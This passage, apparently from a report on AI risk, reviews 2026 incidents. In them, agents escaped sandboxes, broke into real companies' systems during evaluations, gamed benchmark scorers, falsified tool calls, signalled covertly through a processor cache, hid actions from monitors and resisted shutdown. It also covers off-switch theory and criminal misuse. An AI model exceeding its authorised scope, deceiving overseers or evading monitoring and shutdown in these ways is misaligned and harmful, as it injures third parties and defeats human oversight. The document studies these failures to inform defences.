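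The agents already had a way to produce the answers the benchmark required, but they expected its automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them as well, a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents were gaming a test, as agents had done in the self-improvement experiments, but this time they attacked other people's systems to do it.

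Two features of the test made this more likely. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow. So capping those budgets would probably have helped.

This is the most serious of the year's cases because the agents defeated a limit that OpenAI had put in place. Giving each sandbox its own copy of the packages would have closed the path they used, and OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June without any new technology. Repairing flaws one at a time looks like a poor defence against agents of this ability, since OpenAI repaired one flaw in early July and agents found another within days. OpenAI has since removed the server from this environment and now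 requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work.

OpenAI argues that its products are safer than its test environment. With the scaffold and instructions from Codex, its coding product, agents compromised out-of-scope systems on ExploitGym at less than 1% of the earlier rate. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in the result. Customers can also use the API with their own scaffold instead of Codex's.

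### Tests with the internet left on by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

All six were exercises in breaking into a fictional target to retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in its instructions that this was a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open, so there was no working limit on Claude's internet access.

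The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run it had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
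- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

The newest model behaved best, which makes Anthropic cautiously optimistic, though it concedes that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for most of the runs, given the instructions, but less convincing for Opus 4.7.

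In a similar case, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of an error in the set-up of a sandbox and changed another company's internal systems, according to the reporter Jyoti Mann's sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's case, where an agent found its own way out. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026).

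Irregular was involved in the tests at all three companies, so the three failures may be closer to one kind of mistake repeated than to independent failures. A simple check from inside the sandbox that the connection was closed would have prevented all six Anthropic runs from reaching a real company. The models gained access and stole data, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they became more capable.

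### The UK institute's studies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July, during a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. This time AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had disabled the developers' classifiers.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

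These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

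According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. AISI acknowledges that it didn't specifically tell the agents to leave the open internet alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some correctly specified runs too. The deployment had no filter on which outside addresses an agent could reach. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations, and they would probably have prevented most of the misbehaviour. The behaviour began on 25 July, but general network monitoring didn't detect it until 28 July, after which AISI stopped every run within an hour.

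AISI then studied the same kind of behaviour in a simulation that put no live system at risk, again with classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Such an attack plants malicious code in software other people install. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model had received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have nudged it towards unusual methods.

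Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs, so it's unclear how reliable the percentages are. They could come from 14 and 3 runs out of 48, or from ten times as many. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it, which AISI considers the main limitation.

AISI's results seem to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Both findings could be true, because ordinary coding offers few reasons to attack anyone and AISI's figure counts completed attacks. A more capable model could complete more attacks without being more willing to attack.

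AISI also tried stricter instructions, which said that only listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. An approval step protects very little if nobody is there to refuse, and here an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

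A further AISI test, published in December, bears on how reliable network defences are. Models had to take over a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them more internal access than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons for caution, including that no human or AI defenders were watching and that some Windows protections were off.

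A developer that keeps the same caps from one release to the next is in effect loosening them as its models improve. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A 24-hour cap would have stopped at least half of the older model's successful runs but let at least half of the newer model's finish.

### Whether any agent improved itself

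Parts of three of the four routes appeared in these accounts, but none of the accounts describes an agent that deliberately changed its own weights or made itself generally more capable.

The message board is the closest case to scaffold change. METR found that the agents on it reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They built shared tools, and what one agent learned remained available after its run ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server. This worked like the saved note in the rainfall example, but on a much larger scale and in an environment where nobody had meant to give the agents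 a lasting memory. The agents mostly accumulated access and tools for one benchmark. Deleting the files and changing the passwords removes much of that, but would not undo an improvement to an agent's design.

Some agents altered their scaffold by replacing part of the software that carried out their tool calls. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained tool calls falsified in this way. Falsifying the calls let agents disguise what they were doing but didn't make them better at the task.

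While the research model was still in training, its agents' actions affected its weights. Agents sometimes got the right answer by going outside the limits set for them, and the training process rewarded them for it, which made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the model's training runs. OpenAI ran the training process, and the known effect was more cheating rather than more ability. In a deployed model with fixed weights, agents' actions can't change the weights unless the developer later trains on records of the model's use.

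Independent replication requires, among other things, skill at getting round obstacles, access to computers, and money. The agents were clearly good at getting round obstacles, and they got some access to computers, running code on Hugging Face's servers and on a machine that another company's customer had rented. But Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out, and OpenAI describes no attempt to copy weights. However, on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure, along with login tokens for the service that stores its secrets. It is unclear how many barriers then stood between them and any model's weights.

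Personal agents deployed separately can still reach each other through email, Slack and shared documents, just as OpenAI's agents did through the package server. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thinks this makes a worm possible, meaning a program that spreads from one machine to the next. Such a worm wouldn't need stolen weights, because it could keep using the developer's model through each victim's account, and it would spread without leaving the deployment.

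### Cases that nobody reports

These incidents alone can't show how often limits hold, because deployments that stay within their limits don't produce incident reports. The available failure rates also can't be generalized. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, while at AISI, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about one run in five. These rates differ because they count different acts under different conditions, and neither applies to a customer's agent with its safeguards on.

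Failures of these limits may also go unnoticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic found the intrusions only because another company's accident had prompted it to look.

Routine tests are more informative about frequency because the total number of tests is known. AISI found that every model it tested on its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, that is, to reach the goal by taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

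According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR's own work at OpenAI covered neither question.

Nearly all the reported break-ins began with a test that told an agent to attack something, so it is hard to say how agents behave on ordinary work. But one of the earliest escape attempts in OpenAI's account, on 8 May, came from an agent in training whose task was to fill in a spreadsheet. The task required online files that the agent had no permitted way to open.

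## Whether developers can shut a system down

A developer can switch off a limited deployment because it runs on the developer's own computers. This partly supports Sam Altman's 2023 assurance that people control ChatGPT. But a shutdown prevents harm only if the developer notices the problem, decides to act, stops the system, and makes sure no copy is running elsewhere. In 2026, developers could stop a system within hours of deciding to, though they sometimes took weeks to notice that anything was wrong.

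### Noticing the problem

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a different health agency and failed. It then found that, without an account or password, it could make Medicare's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or set up lasting access.

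OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency, a total of 83 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives 84 because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before it gave agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The investigation may explain the delay in telling Services Australia, but not the time OpenAI took to notice the breach.

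The Australian government didn't notice the breach either. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and news of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

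A faster off switch would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner. The breach happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. Canberra time, and the run had presumably ended weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Because of the delay, OpenAI also missed a warning, as its agents began attacking Hugging Face 23 days after the breach. The UK's AI Security Institute had a milder version of the same problem in July, when it took three days to detect its agents' misbehaviour but less than an hour to stop every run.

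OpenAI has since tried to detect suspicious activity sooner. Its monitoring used to concentrate on internal uses of its frontier models and its frontier training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the run if they can't. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity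 being monitored.

An hour is far better than 54 days, but an agent could still finish a break-in like the Medicare one in that time. The hour also starts only when the detectors notice something. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

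People can also see a warning without understanding what it means. OpenAI's staff saw signs in late May that the agents had internet access, but OpenAI writes that they did not yet understand the broader implications. The company did not open a security incident until 5 July.

### Deciding to act

When an alert came on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test that triggered it. Under the new 30-minute rule, a serious alert leads to a pause unless somebody can explain it. This is probably a bigger improvement than it sounds, because on-call staff no longer have to justify interrupting an expensive run.

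OpenAI also stopped work on a larger scale in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it halted frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic halted some of its own evaluations and training environments that summer.

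OpenAI paused frontier training in September in response to another escape. The company had already removed live internet access from frontier training and built what it calls an offline world, a stored version of the web in which models can practise browsing. On 20 September a model got out through an error in the set-up of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Besides pausing training, OpenAI set teams of its most capable hacking agents to search for other weaknesses.

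The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes an account in which agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent changed the cache's contents, and another worked out the message from how long data took to load. OpenAI fixed flaws in several of the programs that isolate agents, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it.

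Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 11 days was enough. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's main reassurance, that its agents found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes where containment depends on a monitor raising the alarm in time. OpenAI restarted training three weeks before METR and Redwood reported their findings. It plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not described those safeguards.

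OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of slowing down to meet safety standards. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the decision stays within the organisation. The commercial loss was limited because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

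In the one case where customers lost a model they were already using, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required an export licence for any foreign national to use either model, even inside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

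The order gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's safeguards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) traces the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon, whose method got the model to find software flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the demonstration the company had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argues that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, but says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process.

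The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Mythos 5 became available again only to selected American organisations.

These cases are weak evidence against the 2023 prediction that businesses would depend on the models too much to accept an outage. OpenAI's pauses affected training and internal research but not its customers, and Anthropic's customers could switch to its other models while Fable 5 was unavailable. None involved withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for years. The cases also show that a developer can find it easier to pause research, which costs it money later, than to turn off a product that earns money now.

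The Fable 5 order also did little to slow the development of successor models. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but its terms allowed American staff to keep using both models for research.

### Stopping the system

The suspension of Fable 5 is good evidence that a developer can stop a deployed model quickly. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet the company was removing access on the day the order arrived. The shutdown did not depend on the model's behaviour, because Anthropic stopped running it for customers.

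An agent might prevent a shutdown by disabling the shutdown script, misleading the person in charge, or taking control of the machines, as OpenAI's agents did with part of the company's research infrastructure in July. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed the off-switch game, a simple model of when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

Suppose an agent is considering an action that has value $U$ to a person. The agent wants what is best for the person but is unsure what $U$ is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Acting has an expected value of $E[U]$, and switching off has a value of 0. If the person knows $U$ and chooses correctly, they allow the action when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is then worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Because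 $\max(U,0)$ is never smaller than $U$ and never smaller than 0,

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

so waiting is at least as good as the better of the other two choices.

Suppose the action's value $U$ is +10 with probability 60% and −20 with probability 40%. Acting immediately has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, because the person stops the action when $U$ is −20. Waiting has the highest expected value, so the agent leaves the decision to the person.

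The agent's reason to wait comes entirely from its uncertainty. If it is certain that $U$ is +10, it expects 10 from either acting or waiting, so it will act if waiting has even a slight disadvantage. It will do so even if it is wrong and the action is really worth −20, which is when people most need the switch.

Human error can also remove the reason to wait. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting in the original example is worth $6 - 14\varepsilon$, which stays above zero until the person is wrong about 43% of the time. A more confident agent has reason to wait only if the person is wrong much less often. If the agent gives +10 a probability of 95% and −20 only 5%, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10.5\varepsilon$. Acting without waiting is then better if the person is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time, and a person who approves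 requests all day could easily be that unreliable.

The game also assumes that the agent wants only what the person wants and that the person sees the action before it happens. OpenAI writes that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. When the agent reached the Medicare portal, nobody was waiting to approve or reject its next step.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the opposite result under other assumptions. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) explains it as a choice between leaving a shutdown button alone, preventing someone from pressing it, and pressing it oneself. Thornley's agent cares only about the consequences of its choice, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If such an agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 0, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, leaving it alone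 has an expected value of 5. If interfering cuts that chance to 10%, the expected value rises to 9, so the agent interferes.

Thorstad's response begins with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but its preference changes once someone asks it not to. An agent's preferences could change in the same way, in which case Thornley's result would not show that the agent resists a shutdown request. Only tests can show which kind of preference a trained model has.

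Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ran the best-known shutdown tests, which covered 13 models. As Thorstad describes the set-up, each model solved a series of mathematics problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would trigger a shutdown script. Schlatter and colleagues counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

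Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Telling the models in the prompt to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when it was told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%.

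One explanation is that the models had been given a task and a conflicting warning, and had to guess which mattered more. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by telling three leading models that complying meant continuing to run the command, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more, so confusion about the instructions probably explains most of the original result.

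Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. He also mentions a 2025 case in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. But he thinks the Palisade tests are weak evidence that an agent would resist when its actions could lead to catastrophe. The tests used a single task in which no harm was at stake, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

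He also questions the argument that almost any capable agent will try to avoid shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. This is a good objection to the claim that resistance is nearly inevitable, but it is much less help to a developer deciding whether to trust a particular model, because developers can't reliably inspect a model's goals.

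In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a new model designed to work for long periods often kept trying when it hit a barrier, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's earlier models would stop and return to the user. Even without any wish to survive, a model as persistent as the new one might get around a shutdown script for the same reason it gets around a firewall, because both keep it from finishing its task.

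Developers should keep the shutdown mechanism where the agent can't edit it. In the Palisade tests, the shutdown script ran on a machine the model was using. Ending the process from a separate machine doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction, provided the agent hasn't gained control of that machine too.

### Making sure no copy runs elsewhere

Stopping a run doesn't remove what the agent has left on other systems, such as the material that helped later agents get back into OpenAI's package server in July. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A leftover password or program is much less dangerous than a working copy of the agent, but a developer has to search the same places for all of them.

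The UK's AI Security Institute separately tests the abilities a model would need to replicate independently, with tasks such as renting a server or copying weights from a poorly protected machine. Over two years, success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60%. The institute ran the tests in controlled settings, so the figures don't measure how often a real escape attempt would succeed.

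To replicate completely, an agent must succeed at several stages in a row. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all of them about 13% of the time. Being able to retry after a failure would raise that rate, and alert defenders would lower it. The little evidence from the real internet suggests that money is still an obstacle, since Mythos 5 couldn't get enough money to pay for a phone number during Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

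Running a copy of a model is not very expensive by a company's standards. A model with 27 billion weights, about the size of the open-weight models in the self-improvement experiments, takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. If renting that GPU costs $3 an hour, running the copy costs about $2,200 a month. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need two servers with eight such GPUs apiece, which would cost about $35,000 a month. These prices are only illustrative, but they suggest that an agent able to earn or steal a modest income could afford to run a small model long before a frontier one. However, the agent would lose much of its ability by moving to the small model.

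Theft of frontier weights is the more serious case, and here a fast response helps. A trillion one-byte weights make a one-terabyte file, which takes about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit per second. If OpenAI's monitors caught the transfer at the start and staff took the full hour that its rules allow before stopping it, the thief would have 45% of the file and could not run the model. Limiting outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed would stretch the transfer to about 22 hours. With a delay like the one in the Medicare case, the copy would have been complete for weeks before anyone looked for it.

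Once a model's complete weights have been copied outside the developer's systems, the developer has no technical means of getting that copy back. The developer can change passwords, ask hosting companies to remove known copies and involve the police, but anyone who has the weights can duplicate them, run them without an internet connection and fine-tune them to remove the model's safeguards.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to shut the model down. It can delete the download page, but copies that others have made keep working. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for more safety tests because, Altman said, the company could not take the model back after release. Matthew Green described the danger of a worm that spreads through customers' accounts. If such a worm relies on a model the developer hosts to plan its next step, the developer can stop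 it everywhere by withdrawing the model. If the worm carries an open-weight model with it, people have to find and clean every infected machine.

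## Evidence on human misuse

In 2023, Sam Altman considered misuse the main near-term danger. A simple argument for this view is that misuse requires only a capable model and a person who wants to do harm, while a takeoff requires a model that can substantially improve itself or its successor, and a runaway agent requires a reason to act against its developer and a way around the developer's limits. Fixed weights don't prevent misuse, because the person uses the model as it is, and an off switch is little help if the developer can't tell a criminal customer from an ordinary one.

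### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding product, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

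The group had built a scaffold that divided each operation into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to begin an attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

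If people had only 10% to 20% of the work left to do, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. That is probably an upper limit, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic can't say how many of the targets the group would have broken into without AI. The case is good evidence that a model can do most of the labour in a real attack, but much weaker evidence about how much harm the model added.

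### What the 2026 threat reports add

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks in about 20 months (OpenAI, 2025). It thought attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster, rather than gaining new offensive abilities. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, suggest that speed alone had become very important. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. That arrangement had seemed new in GTG-1002, but individual criminals were using it less than a year later.

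The worst thefts involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A related theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations took about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work.

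A Russian espionage group had agents revise its malware whenever security products detected it. This resembles the experiments in which coding agents rewrote themselves to pass a test, but here the test was whether the malware could evade other people's defences. The loop improved only the malware, not the model, so it made the attacker more effective without bringing a takeoff closer.

Other attempts at misuse were less successful. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test apparently failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

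Fraud reached far more people. A Chinese company built more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played most of the available matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 fake personas talked with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per user. Anthropic doesn't say how much money the users lost. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found a smaller romance scam in Indonesia whose operators claimed to make thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

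Political influence campaigns mostly failed to attract an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese networks that posted AI-written comments and cartoons, most of which got little or no visible response. OpenAI rated the activity lowest on its impact scale. But in October 2026 it reported its first operation in Category 5, the second-highest level. Russian operators had set up a fake think tank for Latin America and hired local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that the campaign probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The operators' claims of success are unreliable because they asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for.

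These reports can't show what share of use is malicious. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. A separate analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a better indication of frequency. About two-thirds of them (560) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The true number of offenders is probably higher, since a developer sees only the use of its own models and misses some of that. For example, an investigation in Cambodia described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a tip from WhatsApp.

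Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos; all the cases it found involved less capable models. Either the extra safeguards on those two models worked, or some misuse of them went undetected. In both cases, the harm so far is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the best models and no safeguards.

### Misuse that helps a rival build its next model

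Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, is a kind of misuse that contributes directly to the development of successor models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of doing this to Claude without permission, and counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help build training environments and research the design of new models. The aim was presumably to build a competing product rather than to cause harm, so this is misuse more under Anthropic's rules than in the ordinary sense.

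A limited deployment was therefore contributing to another company's self-improvement loop, and Anthropic could not easily stop it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even from exchanges that contain little about dangerous subjects, while the original model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing competitors, and its counts of exchanges don't show how much the rival models improved.

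### The websites that went dark

On 21 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web. The people who had found the flaws with AI were trying to fix them. The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif discovered the flaws in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. The Google-owned firm Wiz found them independently some weeks later, also with AI. PHP's developers prepared a fix in private, but details leaked a day before its planned release, and many operators closed their sites as a precaution.

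KJZZ's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70% of websites* (2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks using the flaws in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day. The American cybersecurity agency confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* reports that one campaign broke into servers in four countries, including systems linked to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

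It is much less clear that AI helped the attackers. Investigators found AI tools on the infrastructure behind the 25 breaches but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack code, according to *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* by the security company Hacktron. The company adds that confirmed break-ins were still much rarer than attempts.

According to KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*, OpenAI said AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did. The known dates fit this claim, but Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the public announcement, and doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Repairs were also slow. Nearly a week after the fix, operators had updated 11.2 million PHP services, while 32.5 million still ran vulnerable versions, according to a count cited in Cybernews'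 *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). If AI finds flaws faster than people install fixes, even well-intentioned discoveries give attackers more flaws to exploit.

Hacktron also tested whether AI could adapt the attack to new targets. Leading models did so within hours, but the open-weight models Hacktron tried failed. This counts in favour of limited deployment, because the models most useful to an attacker were still behind a developer's safeguards. But Hacktron expects the gap between leading and open-weight models to narrow.

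### Trials with and without a model

Case reports show what people did with a model, but not what they would have achieved without it. A controlled trial can estimate the difference.

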